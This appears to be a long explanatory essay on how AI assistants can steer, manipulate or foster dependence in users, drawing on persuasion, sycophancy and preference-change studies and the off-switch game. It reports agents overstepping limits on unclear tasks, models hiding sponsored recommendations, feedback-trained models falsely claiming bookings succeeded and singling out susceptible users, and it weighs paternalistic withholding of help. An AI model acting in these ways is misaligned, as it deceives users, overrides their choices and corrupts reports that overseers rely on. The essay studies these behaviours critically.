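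Coding agents show a related failure when a request leaves something out. Another study that Playtech.ro describes, *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, gave three agents 2,208 incomplete requests for work on computer systems. The agents broke at least one limit in the test scenarios in between 55.8% and 67.8% of runs. For example, an agent might run the right delete command on the wrong server. Warnings about possible consequences did not make the agents significantly less likely to continue when the target was unclear.

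An assistant may also be following someone else's instructions. In a study reported by SoylentNews, Addison Wu, Ryan Liu and colleagues gave 23 models a user's flight request and a hidden instruction from the company running the service to prefer a sponsored airline. The sponsored flight cost \$1,200 to \$1,500, while the alternative cost \$500 to \$699. Eighteen of the models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended it in 28% of cases, the lowest rate among the major commercial models, but concealed the sponsorship every time it did. If the user has asked for the cheapest fare, an assistant that disobeys the company is doing what she asked, so the case for disobedience doesn't depend on the assistant knowing what she wants better than she does.

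## Steering choices and changing what users want

An assistant that always books the flight its user orders can still influence which flight she orders. If it lists the 10 a.m. departure first and the 6 a.m. one last, she will probably pick the later flight more often. Over months it might also change how she feels about early mornings. The objection that assistants steer people covers both effects, but they need to be considered separately because a persuasive message can change what she chooses today without changing what she will want next year.

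### Nudges

Putting the early flight last is a nudge. It changes how the assistant presents the options and predictably shifts her choice, but it removes no option and barely changes her incentives. Thaler and Sunstein popularized the idea in *Nudge* (2008). In one of their examples, an employer enrols staff in a pension plan unless they opt out. Many more people save this way than when they have to sign up, although leaving the plan takes little effort.

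Defenders of nudging argue that flights have to be listed in some order and any order will affect choices, so it may as well be one that makes people better off by their own standards. They also argue that a nudge leaves people free, because a user who wants the 6 a.m. flight only has to scroll down.

The appeal to inevitability shows that the assistant must choose an order, but not that it must choose one that will change her decision. It could sort by price or departure time, or ask her how she wants the list sorted. Hausman and Welch (2010), in *To Nudge or Not to Nudge*, reply to the appeal to freedom that a person can keep every option and still lose some control over how she evaluates them, because many nudges exploit flaws in how people decide, such as inertia. She can examine and reject a reason the assistant gives her, but she can't do that with a flight's position on a list unless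 she notices it.

This reply doesn't count against every nudge. A reminder that the airport train starts at six works by making her think, but a default works best on people who don't think about it. Telling people about the default may not help much. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged*, Loewenstein and colleagues (2015) told people that a form about end-of-life care contained a default, and the default still had most of its effect. Those people may have been happy with the default, or a warning may not be enough to counteract it.

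### Nudges that adapt to the user

The pension default is the same for every employee and doesn't change from month to month, so a union or a journalist can examine it. The legal scholar Karen Yeung argued in *'Hypernudge'* (2017) that nudges built on large amounts of personal data are different, because software can present options differently to each person, observe what she does, and adjust the presentation at once. Such a nudge is harder to notice, because she has no fixed version to compare with her own, and harder to resist, because the system can try another arrangement when one fails. Yeung doubts that agreeing to a privacy notice makes this acceptable.

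Yeung wrote before assistants could hold much of a conversation. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024) notes that older recommender systems are usually static, whereas a chatbot can argue for a product, and its user may not be able to tell information from steering. In *Artificial Influence* (2023), Burtell and Woodside give the example of a program that encourages patients to exercise. The program could contact each patient as often as is most effective for her and adjust its messages based on results with earlier patients.

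Evidence that tailoring makes messages much more persuasive is mixed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) cites one study in which messages matched to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive, and another in which personalisation had only small effects. If adaptive nudges are unusually powerful, that may be more because they are persistent and hidden than because they closely fit the user's character.

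### How far a conversation moves people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In most of them, a participant rated her agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat of about 14 minutes with a persuader. The researchers didn't tell her whether the persuader was a person. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people 8.3 points further than a chat about a neutral topic did. The models moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did. After about eight hours of coaching on the models' methods, the debaters were still 4.1 points behind.

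The models' lead disappeared when the researchers held them to roughly the debaters' speed and message length. Models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without the restriction and about 12 with it. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor judges of accuracy, as the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

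These findings make it harder to distinguish giving reasons from bypassing judgment. A list of facts looks like the kind of influence that Hausman and Welch would accept, but nobody can check 37 claims in 14 minutes, and some participants may have taken the number of claims as a sign of a strong case. Others may have come across the one argument they found convincing, which is a good way to change one's mind. Hackenburg and colleagues say they can't separate these explanations with their data.

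Five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. In a separate experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 got people to give an extra 21.3 pence of a £1 bonus to charity, compared with 6.6 pence for professional fundraisers. About four and a half months later, the researchers detected no effect of either persuader on a new donation, and no difference between the two groups. A single conversation therefore affects an immediate decision much more than lasting attitudes. But an assistant may talk to its user every day, and the experiments didn't test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

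*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studied a choice closer to an assistant's daily work. The researchers asked 2,012 American e-book readers to pick a book from a large catalogue, after randomly designating a fifth of the titles as sponsored. With a search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of readers picked one. With a chatbot that merely showed them first, 26.8% did. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade readers, the figure rose to 61.2%, and only 22.3% of those readers reported any bias. Adding a warning and "Sponsored" labels lowered the figure to 55.5%, which was not a significant drop. When the chatbot was told to hide its intent, 40.7% of readers picked a sponsored book, and only 14.6% reported any bias.

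The chatbots praised sponsored books almost without exception, but the tactics that best predicted success were attaching warnings to the other books and describing them flatly. These tactics come close to hiding a flight from the user. An assistant could describe the 10 a.m. departure in three warm sentences and give only the flight number for the 6 a.m. one, without saying anything false about either.

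Readers could then keep their book or take \$1 instead. Those who had talked to a persuasive chatbot kept the book about as often as the others, and Salvi and colleagues infer that persuasion produced genuine conviction. That is a generous reading, since well over half the readers took the dollar, whether or not they had talked to the persuasive chatbot. Perhaps many of them had no settled preference among books they hadn't read, and the chatbot gave them one. Infante and colleagues think people can lack settled preferences in this way.

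Telling a model not to deceive doesn't remove its influence. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants read one-sided cards, while others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of promoting one option. The researchers told the model not to deceive in half of these conversations, and to use tactics such as appeals to fear and guilt in the other half. In the conversations about public policy, 8.8% of its replies contained a manipulative tactic when it was told not to deceive, compared with 30.3% when it was told to use such tactics.

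The two sets of instructions often produced similar results, though. In one task, participants divided imaginary money between a safe fund and a risky one. Among those who initially leaned the opposite way from the cards or the model, 35% switched after reading the cards, 62% after talking to the model instructed not to deceive, and 65% after talking to the model instructed to manipulate. The instructions made more difference to choices between health supplements, where the corresponding figures were 46%, 41% and 55%. A ban on manipulative tactics would still protect the user's reasoning, but it might do little to limit how much an assistant influences her choices, at least about money.

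### When an assistant can change the preferences it serves

Milli and colleagues assumed that the user has fixed weights for the robot to learn, and London and Heidari also took the user's values as given. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. The paper, which Russell co-authored, makes precise his worry that a machine might change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

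They start from the standard model of step-by-step decisions, the Markov decision process. At each step $t$ the world is in some state $s_t$, the system takes an action $a_t$, and a fixed reward function scores what happens. Carroll and colleagues add a "cognitive state" $\theta_t$, which covers anything that affects how the person evaluates outcomes, such as her preferences, beliefs and moods. Each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$. A single rule gives the probability of the next state of the world and the next state of the person:

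$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t).$$

The system's action can therefore change both the world and the person who judges it. Since the same action may score well under one $\theta$ and badly under another, "maximise her reward" has no definite meaning until the designers specify which $\theta$ to use.

Take Bob, whose recommender system can show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. By his original preferences, seeing this material is worth −100. But seeing it turns him into a believer, and by a believer's preferences each further exposure is worth +100. If the system stops, he goes back to his original views. Suppose that leaving the original Bob alone is worth 0, and that the system maximises his total satisfaction, scoring each step by the preferences he has at that step. Over $H$ steps, showing him the material every time gives

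$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100(H-2).$$

If the system converts Bob, it loses 100 points over one step and breaks even over two. It comes out ahead from three steps on, and gains 800 points over ten. This is true even if nobody programs it to deceive Bob or sell him anything.

Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for people whose preferences can change from one set to another but not back. If a person's long-run average satisfaction can be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, a system that maximises satisfaction at each moment and plans far enough ahead will cause the change.

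The mathematics alone doesn't justify treating the converted Bob's preferences differently, though it is natural to object that they shouldn't count because the system produced them. The same numbers could describe a boy who starts piano lessons instead of reading conspiracy theories, hating them at first and later loving them, yet most people would want his teacher to carry on. One can also question whether the later Bob's pleasure should offset the earlier Bob's dislike point for point, but designers who reject that sum must still decide what to replace it with.

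### Eight possible aims

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that designers might choose. The table assumes that Bob starts with his original views.

| Objective | Which preferences score each action | What happens to Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those he has at that moment | The system converts him if it plans at least three steps ahead | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
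| Final reward | Those he has at the end | The system converts him even over a single step | Ignores his earlier objections |
| Initial reward | Those he has at the start | The system leaves him alone | Can lock in his early preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | Those he would have had by then without the system | The system leaves him alone | Gives up on helping his preferences improve, and may still influence him |
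| Constrained real-time reward | Those he has at that moment, if the system doesn't alter how they develop | The system leaves him alone | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Those he has now, looking one step ahead | The system leaves him alone | Allows influence that pays off at once |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | Depends on the set | Someone has to choose the set, and the system may still influence him |
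| ParetoUD | Every set he could come to have | The system leaves him alone | Often allows only inaction |

A system that goes by a person's initial preferences does badly if Bob is already a believer. It keeps him one, and if he somehow recovers, it converts him again. Such a system can even push someone away from the preferences it is meant to satisfy. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. The system encourages him until he becomes one. He then hates the life and scores every further step at −10, but the system keeps him a poet. Scoring by the preferences he would have had without the system can lead to the same result.

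Looking only one step ahead protects Bob from being converted, but it doesn't protect people from clickbait, which pleases them now and reduces their trust later. A system with a longer horizon would account for that loss, which was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. But a longer horizon also makes converting Bob worthwhile, so no single horizon avoids both problems.

ParetoUD is the authors' own proposal. UD stands for "unambiguous desirability". A policy $\pi$, which is a complete plan of action, passes only if every set of preferences the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing:

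$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta.$$

Here $EU_\theta$ is the expected total reward under $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of never acting. From the policies that pass, the designers pick one that no other passing policy can beat under one set of preferences without doing worse under another. This permits beneficial influence, such as teaching, as long as every possible version of the pupil would approve. But one version's objection is enough to rule it out. The original Bob objects to every exposure to conspiracy theories, which leaves only inaction.

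In this analysis the system knows all of the person's possible preferences and how they change, so better preference inference wouldn't remove the problem.

### Alice and the fast food

Carroll and colleagues use the example of Alice to ask whose preferences an assistant should serve. Alice has health problems, so she asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her fast food. Both requests are orders from a competent adult about her own life, and the assistant has to disobey one of them. The principle that it should follow her orders over its own estimate of what she wants therefore doesn't settle what it should do.

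The earlier Alice has a good case, because she foresaw this request and said what to do about it, as Odysseus did when he told his crew to keep him tied to the mast however much he begged. An assistant that refuses is carrying out her judgment with her consent, so by Dworkin's conditions it isn't acting paternalistically. Some people want this kind of help. GAMSTOP, a British scheme, blocks people from gambling websites at their own request for at least six months, and they can't cancel early.

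But the later Alice has to live with the refusal, and she may have a new reason to want the burger, such as an all-clear from her doctor or a decision that eating one with her friends is worth it. Parfit describes a young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates and fears that he will lose his ideals. He signs a document giving the land to the peasants, which only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise never to do so, even if he begs her. He asks her to regard the man who begs as no longer him. Some readers think she should keep the promise, but his argument requires a radical view of what makes someone the same person, and Alice probably doesn't regard her hungry self as somebody else.

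The assistant could avoid much of this conflict by asking her, when she makes the first request, how she wants to be able to cancel it. A 24-hour delay would stop most lapses but let a real change of mind through. If they haven't agreed on terms, it should probably remind her of what she said and then place the order if she insists. To refuse, it would have to judge that today's request is a lapse, which requires the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann showed can't be inferred from her behaviour. It also matters how much the assistant controls, because she can ring the restaurant herself if it only declines to place the order, but can't easily act on her new decision if it also blocks her card.

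Carroll and colleagues imagine an assistant that has learned to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. Soothing her worries about her health does this better than encouraging good habits, so the assistant soothes her. She stops worrying, eats what she likes and is truly content. The assistant never has to refuse her anything, and she ends up approving of what it did, but she would have been horrified by this outcome when she first asked for help.

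### Training on approval

Companies commonly train language models on people's ratings of finished answers. Carroll and colleagues compare this to the final-reward objective, because the rater judges the answer after it has affected her. If flattery or a confident tone wins her over, she gives the answer a higher score.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and colleagues (2024) trained models to win approval from simulated users in settings such as therapy chats and travel bookings. The models learned to say that a booking had succeeded when it had failed, and one advised a recovering addict to take a little methamphetamine. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to single them out and behaved properly with everyone else, so an average score would hide the problem. Extra safety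 training and filtering helped in some settings but produced subtler manipulation in others. The models were small and are now two years old, and the users were played by other language models. The experiment shows that such training can produce manipulation, but not how often this happens in products.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because it flattered users. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that people rated flattering replies as better, although these replies left them less willing to repair a quarrel. Users' approval can therefore reward flattery, which makes it a poor measure of whether an assistant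 has served them well. Neither source shows that current assistants change what people want in the long run.

### Which changes are legitimate

A ban on all influence would rule out teaching and therapy, so designers need a way to tell acceptable changes from unacceptable ones. One approach is to judge a change by how it came about. Akbulut and colleagues contrast rational persuasion, which offers evidence and lets a person scrutinise it, with manipulation, which bypasses or weakens her ability to reason. Nora Ammann, who has written on legitimate value change, similarly asks how far the person directed the process. Bob's recommender fails these tests if it exploited his fears, but the tests are harder to apply to the 37 claims, some of them false, that he willingly listened to in 14 minutes.

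Another test is whether the person would accept the change if she knew its cause. The philosopher John Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, holds roughly that a desire is her own if she wouldn't have resisted its development had she paid attention to it. Salvi and colleagues tried something similar when they told their readers which books were sponsored and let them choose again between the book and the dollar. Among readers who had faced a persuasive chatbot, the share who kept the book fell by about five percentage points, so most stood by their choice. Little was at stake, however, and the converted Bob might also say he is glad somebody opened his eyes. Christman therefore requires that nothing be distorting the person's reflection on the question, but people would dispute whether Bob meets that condition.

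A third possibility is to let people say in advance which changes they want. Someone who takes a class to learn to love opera has asked for her tastes to change, but she hasn't asked to adopt her teacher's politics. Carroll and colleagues say their model can't express such requests directly, and they suggest extending it so that a reward function can score a change from one set of preferences to another. An assistant could also ask permission before trying to change a user's habits, as it would before accessing her calendar. Asking permission wouldn't cover gradual changes that nobody planned.

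Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou (2025) argue in *The Intercepted Self* that preferences arise from a person's dealings with other people and with technology, and that an assistant acting on her behalf may help shape her habits. If they are right, what she would have wanted without the assistant is not a standard free of outside influence, since she might have picked up those wants from advertising. Comparing it with what she wants now is still useful, because it at least shows what the assistant has changed.

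Carroll and colleagues say designers should consider whether to build a system at all when no action would be good by every set of preferences a person might come to have. This advice is practical for a tool with one purpose, such as a recommender for children. It is much harder to follow for a general assistant, because users ask it about everything from flights to religion and will disagree with one another, and sometimes with their earlier views, about which changes in their preferences were for the better.

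## Dependence on the assistant's judgment

Suppose a user has let her assistant plan every trip for two years. It has correctly inferred which flights she would want, never booked against her instructions, and had no effect on her tastes. It has also saved her many hours of tedious planning. But she no longer compares flights, doubts she could plan a trip alone, and has started asking the assistant whether she should visit her sister at all. Although she was happy with every trip, a critic may still think relying on the assistant has harmed her.

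The critic's argument has five steps:

1. A user regularly hands decisions to an assistant, which makes them as she would wish.
2. People who stop making a kind of decision get worse at it and trust their own judgment less. *(Contested.)*
3. The decisions she hands over include some that shape her life. *(Contested.)*
4. A person is the author of her life only if she makes enough of those decisions herself. *(Contested.)*
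5. So she loses some of her agency and some of the authorship of her life, even though she approves of every result.

This objection gets stronger as the assistant gets better at inferring preferences. A user whose assistant is always right has little reason to check its bookings, so she loses the practice she would get from checking an assistant that often made mistakes.

Experiments can test premise 2, but premise 4 is a claim about what matters in a life, and it would apply even to someone whose skills never faded. On this view, a woman who is able to choose a career but lets a program choose it has given up some of the authorship of her life.

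### What people hand over, and why

In *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants*, the philosopher John Danaher examines a version of the objection from the writer Nicholas Carr, who argues that automation weakens the mind. Carr's evidence includes a 2006 experiment by Christof van Nimwegen and colleagues, in which people solved a puzzle about ferrying missionaries across a river without cannibals eating them. Some used software that showed which moves the rules allowed, and others had no such help. The assisted group was faster at first, but the unassisted group later made fewer wrong moves and, after eight months, better remembered how to solve the puzzle.

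This is evidence that help can stop people from learning something new. It is weaker evidence that help makes people lose skills they already have, such as the traveller's ability to book flights, which she had before she used an assistant. The effect may also depend on the tool's design. According to the complexity scientist David Krakauer, skilled abacus users can still calculate well without an abacus because they have learned to picture one, whereas using a calculator doesn't make people better at arithmetic.

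Danaher accepts that people probably do get worse at tasks they hand over, but denies that this is always bad. He finds budgeting tedious and was never good at it. When his bank began sorting his spending automatically, he stopped keeping track in his head and saved more money. He lost nothing he cared about, because he values budgeting only for its results. Other activities are valuable partly because a person does them herself. "I love you" may be worth little to a man unless his partner is thinking of him when she says it. But if he asks her to text him when her plane lands, a program can send the message, since he only wants to know that she is safe.

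Danaher therefore advises people to keep practising a skill if its main value lies in using it, or if they are at high risk of losing access to the assistant. Otherwise, handing the task to the assistant may do no harm. It may even improve someone's judgment, because people who are short of money or time tend to think so much about the shortage that they think less well about other things.

Danaher also argues that Carr must show either that the loss spreads beyond the task handed over or that it affects an especially valuable ability. He was writing about Siri and apps that send ready-made romantic messages. The loss has more chances to spread with an assistant that handles travel, money and mail, because all three tasks involve weighing reasons and making decisions. That is a reason to suspect a wider effect, though it doesn't show that one occurs.

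Danaher responds to premise 4 by pointing out that a person who follows a recommendation has usually decided to rely on it, for reasons she understands. He thinks a serious problem arises only when she defers automatically. But people also do many things automatically without a machine, such as driving a familiar road or replying "I love you too", and few would say that this makes their lives less their own. The critic can't demand conscious thought about everything, so premise 4 is plausible only for decisions that matter. These include whether to visit her sister, but usually not which flight to take.

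### Distorted beliefs, values and actions

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain et al., 2026), a study by Anthropic and two outside researchers, looked for signs of harmful dependence in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. It calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments don't reflect her own values, or her actions don't fit those values.

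Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could distort her beliefs by convincing her that the forest is only scrubland. It could distort her value judgment by pressing her to put economic needs above the protection of nature, which she cares about more. Or it could draft a public comment that doesn't express her position, and she might send it because she is short of time.

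A conversation rarely reveals what someone's values are, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for distortion. Claude Haiku 4.5 first filtered out conversations with negligible relevance, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe". For actions, asking "should I send this now?" counts as mild, regularly delegating significant decisions as moderate, and handing over many decisions in several parts of life as severe. Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates:

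| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 that could severely distort someone's beliefs. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those about software. The definitions partly explain this gap, since they count help with technical tasks as harmless. The figures would not include a programmer who was forgetting how to program, because Sharma and colleagues don't count losing a skill as disempowerment unless the person needs it to see the world accurately or to judge and act by her values.

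Most people in these conversations asked Claude what to do, whether they were in the wrong, or what to write to a partner, and they usually accepted the answer. In about 1 in 2,500 conversations, the user seemed severely dependent on Claude, and some of these users asked whether to shower or eat first. This fits the objection that people give up decisions willingly, though some may have been depressed or exhausted before they opened the app.

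The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred, and found apparent distortion of beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of actions in 0.018%. In the cases involving actions, people typically sent a message that Claude had drafted and then regretted it, and some said it didn't sound like them. These rates are probably too low, because most people who regret a message don't return to the same conversation to say so.

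The researchers studied change over time in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics can't explain the whole increase. But the people who give ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss their troubles, and the researchers couldn't separate these explanations.

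Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential more thumbs up than average. Ratings were below average when users seemed to have acted on a distorted value judgment or in a way that didn't fit their values. These lower ratings are less informative than they look, because the researchers often identified such cases by the user's expressions of regret, and someone who regrets taking advice is unlikely to praise it. Users who had apparently adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated the conversations highly.

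Anthropic has an interest in these results and used its own models to grade its own product. Outsiders can't inspect the conversations. On a test set, over 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale this counts a "moderate" rating as agreeing with a "severe" one. A one-level error could change the rate of severe cases considerably. In the study's favour, the company published unfavourable findings and its grading prompts, so other developers could run the same analysis.

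The study also examined each conversation separately, whereas the objection is about what happens to a person over months or years. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained interaction with AI, by Kirk and colleagues and by Luettgau and colleagues. Neither found a discernible long-term benefit to psychosocial health or well-being, but these results concern how people feel and don't show whether they become worse at making decisions.

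### An adviser that takes the user's side

Someone who relies on an assistant's judgment is worse off if that judgment leans towards whatever she already thinks. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 models on requests for advice and descriptions of bad behaviour. The tests included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had decided that these posters were, but the models sided with them 51% of the time.

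The study's best-known result is that models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This seems to mean 49 percentage points, since that matches the average result across the three sets of test questions. For general requests for advice, the human answers came from popular Reddit replies and professional columnists, who endorsed the person's action 39% of the time. A friend might well be more indulgent than a columnist, so the gap between an assistant and the people someone would otherwise ask could be smaller.

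Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a model that either readily took their side or didn't. Those who talked to the flattering model rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise mend things. In a separate experiment with invented quarrels, a neutral, machine-like tone didn't reduce the effect. In another, telling people that the reply came from an AI didn't reduce it either.

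Every group in the experiments in Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint received advice, so the results show that people's judgments follow the adviser's verdict, but not what they would have concluded alone. A participant who decided to apologise because a stricter model disagreed with her may have relied on it just as much as one who was reassured by a flattering model. The word "dependence" in the preprint's title is rather strong, because the experiments measured trust and willingness to use the model again after a single exchange. The preference for flattering replies was also modest, with a difference in rated quality of about 9%.

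Anthropic says that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next. Its study suggests that reducing sycophancy further won't be enough to prevent dependence, because an assistant can give frank and accurate advice to someone who asks it to decide everything.

### When the assistant withholds help

Suppose the assistant declines to book the traveller's next flight so that she practises doing it herself. Its developers want to protect her agency, but she asked for help with her own affairs and the assistant refused for her own good. On Shiffrin's account this is paternalistic, because the assistant substitutes its judgment for hers about which skills are worth keeping. If the refusal rests on doubts about her ability to decide sensibly, Quong would object too. So an assistant can wrong her by trying to prevent dependence, although always doing as she asks may make her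 more dependent.

Attempts to measure support for users' agency run into this difficulty. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) scores assistants on six behaviours related to agency, using language models to simulate users' questions and evaluate the replies. Support was low to moderate overall. Anthropic's models did best on average but worst at avoiding manipulation of the user's values, so a single score can hide a serious weakness. In a separate test, Sharma and colleagues treated a reply as supporting agency if, for example, it refused to make a value judgment for the user or directed the user to their own values. Such a reply is unhelpful and slightly condescending to someone who has thought about the question for weeks and wants a second opinion. Their automated grader also sometimes scored one of two replies with identical advice higher merely because it added something like "but you know best".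 A model trained to score well on such a test might learn to add the phrase without supporting the user's judgment.

The simplest solution is to let the user set the level of help. She could have the assistant book her flights but only ask her questions about family decisions. It would then be holding back at her request, as it did for the programmer in Yang's collection. She could sensibly use Danaher's distinction to choose, keeping the activities she values doing and handing over those she values only for their results. But people may choose badly. The ratings in both studies suggest that users like the replies most likely to weaken their judgment, and someone who has lost confidence may ask for more help because of it. Still, adults are entitled to rely on others more than is good for them, and many rely on accountants and spouses in this way.

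The assistant could also offer reasons instead of verdicts. If she asks which flight to take, it could say that the early one allows a full day with her sister and that her last three early flights left her exhausted. In a quarrel, it could describe how things might look to the other person, which the flattering replies in Cheng and colleagues' preprint did less often. This helps her think the decision through and keeps her in practice. It suits decisions about how to live more than chores, where she may simply want a ticket. It also offers less protection than it seems to, because people can accept a list of reasons as passively as a verdict, especially when it contains more claims than they can check. And if she has heard the reasons and still asks what the assistant would do, refusing to tell her also withholds help.

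A more restrained policy is to help as asked and intervene only when there are signs of harm. Sharma and colleagues think that in an acute crisis, such as a risk of suicide, safety should come before empowerment. Soft paternalists could often agree, since the person may not be choosing freely. Outside a crisis, the signs are harder to read. People who have adopted false beliefs often seem satisfied, and a gradual loss of confidence may be visible only to someone monitoring many conversations. False alarms would also be common. If 1 conversation in 2,500 involves severe dependence and a detector wrongly flags 1% of the others, it will raise about 25 false alarms for every real case.

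For a competent adult, the user's own setting should therefore come first. If the assistant notices a warning sign, it has good reason to mention it and ask whether she still wants the same level of help. This is close to the periodic check-ins that Sharma and colleagues suggest. A mistaken refusal is worse than a mistaken check-in, because it takes away help she was entitled to ask for instead of briefly irritating her. If she asks for the third morning in a row whether to shower or eat first, the assistant can answer, say that she has been asking this a lot, and suggest that she talk to someone she trusts.

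## When uncertainty about preferences makes a machine defer

Designers would have to add this kind of check-in as a rule. Researchers on assistance games argue that a machine may not need such a rule. If it aims only to satisfy its user's preferences and isn't sure what they are, asking her will often be the best way to satisfy them. The researchers have proved this for a simple case, and it is their main reply to the objection that an assistant will override its user.

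### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proves that uncertainty about preferences can make a machine defer. In its model, a robot is considering an action. The human knows what the action is worth to her but can't write her preferences down in full, so the robot has only a range of guesses. The robot moves first. It can switch itself off, act at once without giving her a chance to stop it, or tell her what it plans to do and wait for her to let it go ahead or switch it off.

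Let $U$ be the value of the action to her, and let switching off count as 0. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is $\mathbb{E}[U]$. If it waits and she makes no mistakes, she allows the action when $U$ is positive and stops it when $U$ is negative, so the result is worth $\max(U, 0)$. Whatever $U$ turns out to be, $\max(U,0)$ is at least as large as $U$ and at least as large as 0. The same must hold on average:

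$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \geq \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0).$$

So the robot never expects to do worse by waiting. If it thinks that $U$ could be positive or negative, it expects to do strictly better. The advantage of waiting is

$$\Delta = \min\{\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\ \ \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\}.$$

If the robot would otherwise have acted, $\Delta$ is the expected loss the human prevents by stopping it in the harmful cases. If it would otherwise have switched itself off, $\Delta$ is the expected gain she allows.

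The proof requires her decision to depend on $U$. Suppose lightning sometimes hits the switch, so that a waiting robot goes ahead with a fixed probability $q$. Waiting is then worth $q\,\mathbb{E}[U]$, which is never more than the better of acting and switching off, so the robot has no reason to leave the switch exposed to lightning, even though it has a reason to leave it in her hands.

### The flight in numbers

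In the flight example, acting at once means silently booking the 10 a.m. flight. Switching off means dropping that plan and booking the 6 a.m. flight as ordered, which counts as 0. Waiting means asking her.

Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that the later flight would be 10 points better for her than the early one, and a 30% chance that it would be 15 points worse. Silently booking it is worth

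$$0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 15 = 7 - 4.5 = 2.5.$$

If the assistant asks and she answers correctly, she takes the later flight when it is better and keeps the early one when it isn't:

$$0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 0 = 7.$$

Asking is better by 4.5 points, which is the expected loss that she prevents by refusing.

If she never made mistakes, her earlier order would already have shown that the 6 a.m. flight was better, and the assistant would have no reason to ask. The 70% makes sense only if she may have overlooked something when she ordered, such as how the last early start felt. The assumption that she makes no mistakes therefore applies to her answer after the assistant has reminded her.

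She may get that wrong too. Suppose she answers wrongly with probability $e$, whichever flight is better. Asking is then worth

$$0.7(1-e) \times 10 - 0.3e \times 15 = 7 - 11.5e.$$

This beats silent booking when

$$7 - 11.5e > 2.5, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad e < \frac{4.5}{11.5} \approx 0.39.$$

If the assistant's confidence rises to 95%, silent booking is worth $9.5 - 0.75 = 8.75$ and asking is worth $9.5 - 10.25e$. Asking is better only if $e < 0.75/10.25 \approx 0.07$, so the assistant would ask a user who is wrong one time in twenty but not one who is wrong one time in ten.

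In general, let $G$ be the probability that the later flight is better multiplied by how much better it would be, and let $L$ be the probability that it is worse multiplied by how much worse it would be. Silent booking is worth $G - L$ and asking is worth $G - (G+L)e$, so asking is better when $e < L/(G+L)$.

| Confidence that the later flight is better | Value of silent booking | Value of asking if she never errs | Error rate at which asking stops being better |
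|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 6 | 50% |
| 70% | 2.5 | 7 | 39% |
| 80% | 5 | 8 | 27% |
| 90% | 7.5 | 9 | 14% |
| 95% | 8.75 | 9.5 | 7% |
| 99% | 9.75 | 9.9 | 1.5% |

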